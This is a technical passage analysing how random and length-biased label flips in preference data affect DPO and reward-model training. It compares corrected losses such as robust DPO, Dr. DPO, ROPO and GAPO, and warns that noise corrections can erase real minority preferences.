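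The published values suggest that stochastic and Gaussian noise are almost the same. At every noise rate from 5% to 45%, δ is between 1.6 and 1.9 times γ, and a factor of about 1.7 makes a cumulative normal curve and a sigmoid nearly coincide. The next table gives the chance of a wrong label at the 20% settings for summaries, taking δ as the error in the gap.

| Gap between the gold scores | Uniform flips | Stochastic | Gaussian |
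|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% | 3% |

If each score had its own error with a standard deviation of 1.55, as the paper describes, the Gaussian column would be 46%, 32% and 9%. The two kinds of noise could then hardly both produce 20% wrong labels on the same pairs, so δ probably describes the error in the gap between the two scores. Either way, the experiment compares noise that affects all pairs equally, however close their scores are, with noise that falls mostly on close pairs.

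### What flips do to the training target

Suppose a share p of clean labels would favour response A over B, and an experimenter flips every label with probability e. A label now favours A if it did so before and escaped the flip, or if it favoured B and got flipped:

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the new target is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The reward margin that fits a target t is its log-odds, log[t / (1 − t)], so the ideal margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still gets the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

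The margins don't all shrink by the same proportion, though. These are the figures for 20% flips:

| Clean target for A | Target after flips | Clean margin | Margin after flips | Share of margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

No target can rise above 0.8, so no ideal margin can exceed 1.39, and the model loses much of the difference between a clear preference and an overwhelming one. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) treats this change in the log-odds as a bias and proposes a corrected loss that removes it on average.

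*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the same formula, but to allow for errors expected in real labels. It assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which amounts to a 5% chance that the label is flipped.

Stochastic noise instead shrinks every target margin by the same factor. If labels favour A with probability σ(gap / γ), the ideal margin is the gold gap divided by γ. These labels also carry information about the size of the gap, which the "clean" labels in this experiment lack. A clean label always favours the response with the higher gold score, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. With stochastic noise, labels are more mixed for close pairs, so a model with enough data can learn which pairs are close.

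### Small losses, then large ones

Gao and colleagues found that as the noise rate rose, the win rate fell slowly at first and then quickly. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the tuned model still beat the starting model more than half the time on both tasks. At 50%, where labels contain no information, it did slightly worse than the starting model.

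The amount of information left in the labels explains this shape, at least for uniform flips. A set of labels with noise rate e is worth at most (1 − 2e)² times as many clean labels. On that basis, 10,000 labels are worth at most:

| Noise rate | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 |
| 20% | 3,600 |
| 30% | 1,600 |
| 40% | 400 |
| 45% | 100 |

An experimenter with far more labels than the task needs can lose most of the information in them before the model gets worse. Four pairs for each of the 93,000 training entries in the summary data would make about 370,000 pairs, and even 1% of those is 3,700. A developer with 5,000 pairs and 45% noise would have the equivalent of 50 at most, so the benefit at 45% is not good evidence that a small dataset can tolerate that much noise.

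More recent results also show damage from uniform flips, though the curve doesn't always bend so sharply. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates for ordinary DPO with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. In one set of results, they fell from 85.4% to 80.4% and then 69.8%, so the second drop was about twice as large as the first. In another, they fell almost steadily, from 72.2% to 64.6% and then 56.1%.

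Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the three kinds of noise at a given noise rate, and they conclude that the rate determines performance, rather than the type. This result was almost inevitable for stochastic and Gaussian noise. It is more surprising for uniform flips, which reverse obvious comparisons as often as close ones. But the finding covers only errors that don't favour any particular kind of response, and only one type of noise at a time. Flips that consistently favour longer responses, or that an experimenter aims at the hardest pairs, may do more harm at the same rate.

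Stronger regularisation, which is meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, didn't help. A larger β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, brought no general improvement and sometimes made results worse. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly lowered the win rate.

### Filtering with the gold model

Removing doubtful pairs worked better. Gao and colleagues calculated a confidence, σ(gap), for each pair and trained only on pairs whose confidence was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of at least 1.39 points, filtering improved the win rate at every rate of stochastic and Gaussian noise on both tasks, even though it removed more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much data and made results worse. Filtering didn't help against uniform flips at any threshold.

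The confidence came from the gold model's own scores, which also determine the correct labels, so anyone with those scores could correct every label instead of filtering. The filter must have dropped pairs whose gold scores were close, regardless of their labels. If it had used the scores to check the labels, any threshold above 0.5 would have removed every wrong one, but the noise rate under uniform flips stayed the same at every threshold.

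Much of the result then follows from how the researchers made the noise. Stochastic and Gaussian errors fall mostly on close pairs, so dropping those pairs lowers the noise rate. At the 20% setting for summaries, stochastic noise reverses at most 18% of labels at any gap above 1.39, and far fewer at wide gaps. Uniform flips are equally common at every gap, so dropping close pairs leaves the noise rate unchanged. The experiment also showed that cleaner labels can be worth more than twice as many noisier ones, which arithmetic alone couldn't establish.

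A developer would have to estimate the gap with an ordinary reward model, probably one trained on the same noisy labels. Gao and colleagues mention other ways to estimate confidence, such as querying several models, but didn't test them. On real disagreement, Zhang and colleagues found that small reward margins were slightly worse than chance at identifying pairs that divided annotators, though margins were smaller on pairs that most annotators called a tie. A filter based on margins might therefore remove near-ties while keeping most of the pairs that people disagree about.

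### One model as standard and judge

The experiment uses the gold model to determine which labels are correct, how likely stochastic and Gaussian noise are to reverse a label, which pairs the filter keeps and whether the tuned model has improved. It therefore measures how well DPO recovers the gold model's preferences from noisy labels. Measuring this exactly requires a known standard, but the win rate can't show whether people would like the responses.

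The gold model is also imperfect by human standards. In Gao and colleagues' table of earlier noise rates, reward models differ from human labels on 21% to 27% of summary pairs. If their gold model is similar, the labels at "0% noise" already differ from people's on about a quarter of pairs. The judge can't detect any harm from this. If the gold model overrates long summaries, for example, DPO will teach the language model to write long summaries, and the win rate will rise.

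*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared DPO models trained on flipped labels directly with one trained on clean labels, using a separate reward model as the judge. A win rate of 50% would mean that the flips did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. This looks worse than the mild early losses in Gao and colleagues' curves, but the difference may come from the choice of opponent as well as the choice of judge. Two models can both beat a weak starting model most of the time even if one is clearly better than the other. The direct comparison is therefore more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for cleaner labels.

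### Random swaps in human labels

Wu trained reward models on human labels with uniform flips, instead of starting from a gold model's labels. Wu used all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset and flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. At each rate, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text-reading model with 86 million parameters, five times, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion, three times. The test set kept the annotators' original labels.

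Accuracy on the test pairs hardly changed until the labels were close to useless. The drops for DeBERTa were:

| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average reward margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of the labels halves the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma's halves at 32.6%, and argues that developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the damage.

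The flipped-target formula predicts most of this. Flips shrink margins but preserve the order of the responses, so margins should fall while accuracy stays about the same. The ideal margin halves at 25% flips for a pair whose clean target is close to 0.5, at 19% for a target of 0.9, and at lower rates for more one-sided pairs. DeBERTa's halving point of 16.3% fits this pattern, but Gemma's 32.6% is above the formula's 25% maximum. Common training algorithms enlarge weak updates, which could have kept Gemma's margins from shrinking as much. Wu also estimated the halving point from only five swap rates. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more noise, but the two models also differ in design and learning rate, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size is the reason.

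A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every score would leave the same response first. In reinforcement learning, smaller rewards would count for less against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but developers could compensate by lowering that penalty. Changes in order are more serious, and many can occur with only a small drop in accuracy. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels swapped ranked 11.3% of test pairs in the opposite order from the version trained on unswapped labels. Its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower, so it must have got about 6.1% of pairs wrong that the other version got right, and 5.2% right that the other got wrong. Some of these reversals would probably happen between any two training runs, and Wu doesn't report how many.

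Errors in the test labels also hide some of the damage. Wu puts the existing noise in this dataset at 10–15%. If 15% of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured loss of 4.5 points corresponds to a true loss of 4.5 / 0.7, or about 6.4 points. Statistical tests comparing the noisy model with the clean one detected 10% swaps 64% of the time and 20% swaps every time. These tests have limited practical use because they require a clean model, and a developer who had one would have little need for the noisy model.

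To see whether the damage affects the responses a user would get, Wu ran a best-of-N test. Gemma-3n-E4B, another small language model, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. For each swap rate, Wu used a reward model trained on labels swapped at that rate to select the highest-scoring response from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected responses. Selecting with the model trained on unswapped labels raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose, and with 50% swaps it was about zero, no better than picking at random.

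The judge is biased towards the clean condition here, because it is the same kind of model trained on the same labels. Wu also points out that every reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, even with 50% swaps, which could mislead a developer into thinking that selection was working. The highest score would rise even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 random numbers is larger on average than the highest of two.

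### How much data noise costs

Theory can help explain why some datasets tolerate more noise than others. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyses two kinds of noise that match those above. "ε-mislabeled" data have uniform flips, and "ω-uncertain" data have stochastic noise, with ω in the role of γ. The analysis covers DPO and two related methods and assumes training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice.

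They consider a simplified task with two types of prompt, each of which has its own correct reply. Inside the model, every prompt is a point on a sphere, and the two types form two clusters. Let k measure how tightly each cluster is packed, N the number of training examples and d the number of dimensions. The main theorem states that if the clusters are far enough apart and the noise rate e satisfies

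e ≤ 1/2 − C × (2 + k)/k × √(log N / N)

then, with high probability, the model's error rate on new examples is at most

c × exp(−d k² / (5(2 + k)))

Here c is a constant, and C depends on the angle between the clusters and the length of training. The noise rate doesn't appear in the second formula, so below the limit the guarantee is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones. With thousands of dimensions, the error is practically zero unless the clusters are very loose. The limit moves closer to 50% as N grows or the clusters become tighter.

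The theorem describes the shape of the curve better than it predicts real thresholds. Its conditions require the cluster centres to be more than 157 degrees apart, almost on opposite sides of the sphere. The conditions can all hold at once only with more than 26 billion examples, far more than any preference dataset contains.

Im and Li also prove that the expected error is exactly 50% when half the labels are flipped, and that it approaches this level roughly linearly. A model that is nearly perfect at moderate noise rates must therefore lose accuracy steeply as noise nears 50%, while one that is less accurate from the start declines more evenly. For looser or less separated clusters, the number of examples needed at noise rate e grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, this is about 6 times as many examples at 30% noise, 25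 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

They tested these predictions by training Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or don't express a particular trait. They chose this data because it has less existing noise than Anthropic's human preference labels. The traits were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals between parties that can't communicate. Inside the model, the average positions of the two types of statement were 5.1 units apart for the first trait and 18.3 for the second. As the noise rate rose, accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall in an almost straight line. Accuracy on the acausal-trade statements stayed high up to a larger noise rate and then fell more steeply. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely and tolerated more noise, and a smaller model did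 worse on both measures.

Developers can easily measure this separation before training and use it as a warning sign. However, the replies in this test were a few words long, and each statement had a correct answer. Two full-length responses from the same chatbot often differ much less clearly, so ordinary preference data may tolerate less noise than the acausal-trade statements did.

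## Correcting for uniform flips

An experimenter who reverses labels at random knows the flip rate e and can build it into the training loss. Two variants of DPO do this. Conservative DPO, which DPO co-inventor Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as less certain. Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, is designed to cancel the effect of the flips. Both assume uniform flips at a rate below 50%.

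### Two corrected losses

Let h be the reward margin in favour of the response that the label names as the winner. The ordinary DPO loss is L = −log σ(h), and the loss for the opposite label is L_rev = −log σ(−h). The two methods combine these losses differently:

- **Conservative DPO:** (1 − e) L + e L_rev
- **Robust DPO:** [(1 − e) L − e L_rev] / (1 − 2e)

At a margin of 1, L is 0.313 and L_rev is 1.313. With e = 0.2, the conservative loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513. The robust loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020.

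Conservative DPO gives every pair a soft label of 1 − e. This stops the model from becoming certain about labels that may be wrong, but it doesn't undo the flips. Suppose clean labels would always favour A. Flipping 20% of them lowers the training target from 1 to 0.8. The conservative loss with e = 0.2 then lowers it again, just as a second round of flips would, to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

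Robust DPO does undo the flips, on average. Let a be the loss for the clean label and b the loss for its reverse. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is the clean one, and the robust loss is [(1 − e)a − eb] / (1 − 2e). With probability e the label has been reversed, and the loss is [(1 − e)b − ea] / (1 − 2e). Weighting each case by its probability and adding them gives

[(1 − e)²a − e(1 − e)b + e(1 − e)b − e²a] / (1 − 2e) = [(1 − e)² − e²] a / (1 − 2e) = a

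because (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. In the example, the robust loss is −0.020 for the 80% of labels that are right and 1.647 for the 20% that are reversed. The average is 0.313, the loss for a clean label.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards the correct response in the same example. A negative number means the loss pushes it towards the wrong response.

| Loss | Correct label | Reversed label | Average with 20% flips |
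|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | −0.73 | 0.07 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.07 | −0.53 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 0.60 | −1.06 | 0.27 |

Robust DPO restores the push of 0.27 that ordinary DPO would give with clean labels. But every label, including the wrong ones, has a larger effect than in ordinary DPO, and the method depends on having enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used a third option in 2017, which puts the flip rate inside the logarithm: −log[(1 − e)σ(h) + eσ(−h)]. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is also biased, since its average differs from the clean loss. However, with unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, its minimum is at the same margin as the clean loss's, and it never goes below zero. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with a simple linear model and randomly flipped labels, its average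 error in the estimated preferences was 0.385, compared with 0.406 for robust DPO and 0.632 for ordinary DPO.

### Negative losses and rising variance

The ordinary loss can't be negative, because it is minus the logarithm of a probability. Robust DPO subtracts the loss for the reversed label, which keeps growing as the margin grows, while the loss for the recorded label shrinks towards zero. With e = 0.2, each extra point of margin eventually lowers the robust loss by about a third of a point, so the robust loss has no lower bound.

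For a pair with a single label, the corrected loss in effect sets a target probability of (1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.33, which is impossible to reach. Unless similar pairs have conflicting labels, a model that memorises its training pairs could therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin, becoming ever more confident in even the reversed labels. The theory behind robust DPO prevents this by limiting the size of the model's parameters, and short training runs probably limit it in practice.

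The loss also becomes more erratic as e approaches 0.5. Its two possible values, for a correct and a reversed label, differ by h / (1 − 2e), so its variance is

e(1 − e) h² / (1 − 2e)²

At a margin of 1, the average stays at 0.313 whatever the flip rate, but the standard deviation rises quickly:

| Flip rate | Standard deviation of the robust loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 1.15 |
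| 40% | 2.45 |
| 45% | 4.97 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the variance before dividing by 1 − 2e, so it stays bounded. Leaving out the division doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, but it shrinks the useful signal along with the noise. The correction removes the bias but can't recover information lost to the flips. They estimate that robust DPO still needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as in Im and Li's analysis.

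### The first tests

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews. GPT-2-large had to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. The highest possible reward was about 1.

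| Training | DPO | PPO with a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flips, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flips, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flips, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO matched training on clean labels. The conservative loss made DPO worse but improved PPO. The task suits the correction well because the flips were uniform, the clean labels were clear, and a positive tone is easy to learn. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, the data here contain as much information as up to 400 clean pairs, which may be enough to learn such a simple preference.

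The second test used Anthropic's dialogue data without added flips. The true noise rate was unknown, so the researchers tried values of e from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. With GPT-2-large, the gains were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3% respectively.

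### Rivals that don't need the flip rate

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, which doesn't require an estimate of e. It replaces the average loss over a batch of pairs with

−β′ log( average of exp(−L / β′) )

where β′ is a positive number, by default 1. This gives less weight to labels that the model finds improbable. Suppose a batch has two labels, and the model gives one a probability of 90% and the other 37%. With β′ at 1, their weights are 1.42 and 0.58. With β′ at 0.1, the second label has almost no effect. The name comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually prepares for the worst case by giving more weight to examples with high losses. Dr. DPO does the reverse.

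*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the DPO loss equal to 1 minus the model's probability for the recorded label. With the paper's settings, a label has the most effect on the model's update when that probability is near 0.5, and about a quarter as much when it is near 0. In ordinary DPO, the effect keeps growing as the probability falls. *ROPO* also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, then makes new pairs for the dropped prompts by treating the original responses as better than fresh ones from the model.

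When β′ is 1, Dr. DPO's loss simplifies to minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. Minimising it raises that average, which ROPO's extra term also does. Suppose a share t of the labels favours A, and the model gives A a probability of p. The average probability of a recorded label is then tp + (1 − t)(1 − p). If t is above one half, this is highest when p is 1. Uniform flips below 50% never change which response has the majority, so they don't change this optimum. But because the optimum is the same for any size of majority, the model no longer learns how large the majority was.

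Each paper reports that its own method beats robust DPO. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's data. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the trained model ranks in the same order as the dataset's labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
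|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Robust DPO does better than DPO with 40% of the labels flipped, but has a lower win rate with none flipped. Dr. DPO leads in every column, but its win rate is hard to explain by resistance to noise alone, because it was five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, even though accuracy fell by more than seven points. Either the win rates are imprecise, or the method also changes the responses in ways that have little to do with label errors.

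Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets and had GPT-4 compare their responses with fixed reference responses. Averaged over the six combinations, the win rates were:

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| Conservative DPO | 59.9% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Robust DPO | 63.4% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| ROPO | 74.9% | 74.1% | 73.0% |

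They conclude that robust DPO can't reliably reduce the effect of noise, and suggest that it works only when e matches the true rate exactly. Their results are more favourable to it than that. Robust DPO lost to DPO in all six combinations without flips, but won in three of six at 20% and in all six at 40%. This is what one would expect if the correction does some harm of its own, which its benefits outweigh only when there are enough flips. ROPO's large lead also doesn't come purely from handling noise, since it trains on new pairs that the other methods don't use.

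### Where the methods stand in 2026

Newer comparisons by other researchers support robust DPO over conservative DPO. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues with 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of ordinary DPO. Counting ties as half a win, robust DPO won 61% to 71% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 62% to 76% and conservative DPO 38% to 45%. Dr. DPO scored higher than robust DPO in every setting except summaries with 40% flips.

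Luo and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the opponent was DPO trained on clean labels. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. The last column covers PLC-DPO and their own method, RW-DPO, which both estimate whether each pair's label is wrong.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | RW-DPO and PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% and 53.7% |
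| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% and 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% and 54.0% |

Robust DPO recovered about 85% of the performance lost to label flips at a 10% flip rate, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. This decline is consistent with the variance of its loss function, which rises with the flip rate. A developer with real labels wouldn't know the true flip rate and would probably recover less.

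Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compared Dr. DPO and ROPO with ordinary DPO on original labels, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Dr. DPO's average win rate was 50.3%, so its advantage on Anthropic's data didn't carry over. ROPO averaged 46.7%, with wide variation: 59.6% on UltraFeedback but 34.6% on Nectar, another collection of preference pairs. When the researchers flipped 30% of Nectar's labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, ROPO's win rate over DPO rose from 25.9% to 69.3%. ROPO seems to be a good choice for very noisy labels and a risky one for clean labels. (The same comparison includes a method called "rDPO", but credits it to a paper on response length, so it may not be robust DPO.)

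Robust DPO is therefore a reasonable choice if the flips are uniform and their rate is known, but even then it no longer gives the best results. There is little reason to use conservative DPO to correct for flips.

### Do gains on the original labels reveal noise?

Several of these methods beat DPO on data without added flips. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic's dataset contains label noise, and cite robust DPO's success with e = 0.1 as further support. Liang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from ROPO's lead of 16 points on summaries and 5.6 on general instructions with Mistral-7B.

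The datasets surely contain some wrong labels, but the gains are weak evidence of how many, because changing the loss also changes how strongly the model trains on each pair and how confident it becomes. Methods that limit training on contradictory labels act as regularisation, which can reduce overfitting even when every label is right. Robust DPO instead adds a constant to the weight on each pair's gradient (0.125 when e is 0.1), which could help a model that would otherwise have trained too little.

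Earlier experiments show that such effects can be large. In *The Paradox of Preference*, lowering β had a larger effect than changing the annotator. In *VPO*, the constant target of 0.7, which is conservative DPO with e = 0.3, helped LLaMA 7B greatly but harmed Pythia 2.8B. The gain from a method therefore does not measure the noise in the labels, because it also depends on the model.

ROPO's results also undermine the inference. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and no added flips, the noise-tolerant loss alone reached a win rate of 89.2%. Dropping doubtful pairs raised this to 89.4%, and adding new responses raised it to 91.1%. DPO reached 90.6%, though Liang and colleagues used an existing DPO model instead of training their own. Most of ROPO's improvement came from the new responses, and without them it didn't beat DPO.

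A method can beat DPO on flipped data without identifying which labels were flipped. When Luo and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with 20% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 20% of the total correction, the same share that random guessing would give them. The resulting model still beat one trained on clean labels. With RW-DPO, 43% of the correction fell on flipped pairs, but the win rate was about the same.

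The choice of judge creates another problem. Cho and colleagues found that a reward model disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's labels on 8,000 pairs, and they used the same reward model to judge most of their results. A method that learns less from those labels may win because its outputs are closer to what the reward model prefers, whether or not the labels were errors.

Luo and colleagues' simulations give some support to the inference. With no flips, robust DPO's error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO. An unnecessary correction can therefore increase error, so a method that gains despite this may be correcting real noise in the labels. But the simulated model had exactly the right form for its data, which a language model doesn't, so regularisation has more room to help a language model.

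A more direct test would be to mix the pairs whose labels a method contradicts with random pairs, and have new annotators judge them all without seeing the original labels. If the method has found errors, the new annotators should disagree with the original labels much more often on the contradicted pairs than on the random ones. Fair comparisons with DPO also require tuning its β and training length as much as the other methods are tuned.

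### When the minority isn't mistaken

The correction is most dangerous when the labels reflect a real difference of opinion, because the formula treats every dissenting label as a possible flip. Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists annotators' disagreement alongside their mistakes when it presents robust DPO as a remedy for noisy labels. It suggests values of e from 0.05 to 0.2.

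Given enough labels, the robust loss reverses the flipped-target formula. If a share t of the labels favours A, the corrected target is

(t − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose 60% of users prefer A, 40% prefer B, and every label is sincere. A developer who treats the 40% as flips sets e to 0.4, and the corrected target is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8) = 1. This trains the model as if everyone preferred A, even though 40% prefer B. The same labels would arise if everyone did prefer A and 40% of the labels were flipped, so the loss is the same in both cases.

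Smaller values of e do less damage to an even split, but they can still erase a small minority:

| Share who prefer A | Corrected target, e = 0.1 | Corrected target, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 75% | 81.3% | 91.7% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 117% |

A target of 117% means that the loss has no minimum, and the model can go on increasing its preference for A.

A small change in the target can have a large effect on what a language model writes. In DPO, a margin of h multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(h / β), compared with the starting model. If β is 0.1 and training fits the target exactly, a target of 60% multiplies these odds by about 58. Correcting with e = 0.2 raises the target to two thirds and the factor to 1,024, which makes ordinary DPO's already heavy tilt towards the majority much worse.

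Dr. DPO at its default setting and ROPO's extra term go further, since their ideal probability for A is 100% whenever A has any majority. Liang and colleagues keep a small part of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its softer preferences might help to avoid discrimination against minorities, but they don't test whether it does.

Choosing e by accuracy on held-out labels, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did, won't reveal the mistake. Accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks first, so a model that gives A a probability of 100% scores the same as one that gives it 60%.

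Developers with several labels per pair can at least set an upper limit on e. Uniform flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, so the share of dissenting labels should be at least e on every pair. If 98 of 100 annotators agree on an obvious pair, the uniform flip rate is very unlikely to be 20%. Developers can also show annotators the same pairs again, because random flips make people contradict their earlier choices and a settled minority view doesn't.

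## Errors that follow a pattern

Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of noise hardly matters applies only to errors that don't favour a particular kind of response. Real mistakes may consistently favour one kind. For example, hurried annotators might choose whichever answer is quicker to read.

### Flips that favour short responses

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them according to response length. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset and measured how often the model ranked test pairs in the same order as the labels. For the length-based flips, they say they selected pairs by response length to create a bias towards shorter responses. Presumably, they reversed labels only where the longer response had won.

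| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, length flips | Dr. DPO, length flips | GAPO, length flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

DPO lost one point of accuracy when 10% of labels were flipped at random, but it lost 11.6 points and did little better than guessing when 10% were flipped according to length.

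DPO's accuracy sometimes rises as more labels are flipped, by 2.6 points between 10% and 20% length flips and by 0.6 points between 10% and 20% random flips. Extra errors shouldn't help, so these rises probably reflect chance differences between training runs. The 10.6-point gap between the two kinds of flip at 10% is much too large to explain this way, but the exact shape of the length curve means little.

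Length flips are so harmful because they can make length a better guide to the labels than anything the model learns from the text. If the longer response originally won half of the pairs, reversing 20% of all labels by this rule means the shorter response now wins 70%. A model could then match 70% of the training labels just by choosing the shorter response, while DPO trained on the original labels matched only 63% of the test labels. Random flips leave the split between long and short at 50–50, so they create no such shortcut.

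At a 10% flip rate, the shortcut matches only 60% of labels. This fits the results for Dr. DPO, which held up at 10% and collapsed at 20%, better than those for DPO, which collapsed immediately. DPO may be especially prone to learning about length because it adds up log-probabilities over a whole response. Making every word slightly less likely lowers a long response's score more than a short one's.

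Dr. DPO's accuracy of 44.9% is worse than guessing, which randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels shouldn't cause. Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Once the model has learned to prefer shorter responses, these are the correct labels that favour long responses, so the weighting meant to protect against wrong labels suppresses correct ones.

Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, is designed to find labels that the model has learned only weakly. At each step, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a batch, then gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall further. In a test with 20% of labels flipped at random, it identified the flipped labels moderately well. By the end of training, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted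 fifth.

GAPO was the most accurate of the three methods at 10%, 20% and 30% length flips, but at 40% it did no better than DPO. Flips that follow a rule reinforce one another, so the model may learn them too firmly for this test to detect. Some of GAPO's lead may also come from averaging log-probabilities over a response instead of adding them up, which makes length harder to exploit.

Even random errors can increase a model's reliance on length. In Wu's experiments with random swaps, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the rank correlation was 0.39. A model can't learn a preference for long responses from labels that are pure noise, so this tendency probably came from the starting model or the training process.

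### Which errors change the order

The formula for flipped targets can be extended to errors that depend on which response won. Let p be the share of clean labels that favour the longer response. If a label for the longer response gets reversed with probability a, and one for the shorter response with probability b, the new share is

p′ = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

Uniform flips are the special case where a and b are equal. The next table compares uniform flips at 20% with a rule that reverses 40% of the labels that favour the longer response and none of the others. If the longer and shorter responses each win half of the labels overall, both rules reverse the same number.

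| Clean share for the longer response | After uniform flips (a = b = 0.2) | After length flips (a = 0.4, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 12% |
| 60% | 56% | 36% |
| 80% | 68% | 48% |
| 90% | 74% | 54% |

Uniform flips move each response's share of the labels towards 50% but never across it, so the majority preference stays the same. Under the length rule, the longer response keeps its majority only if more than 83% of the clean labels favour it.

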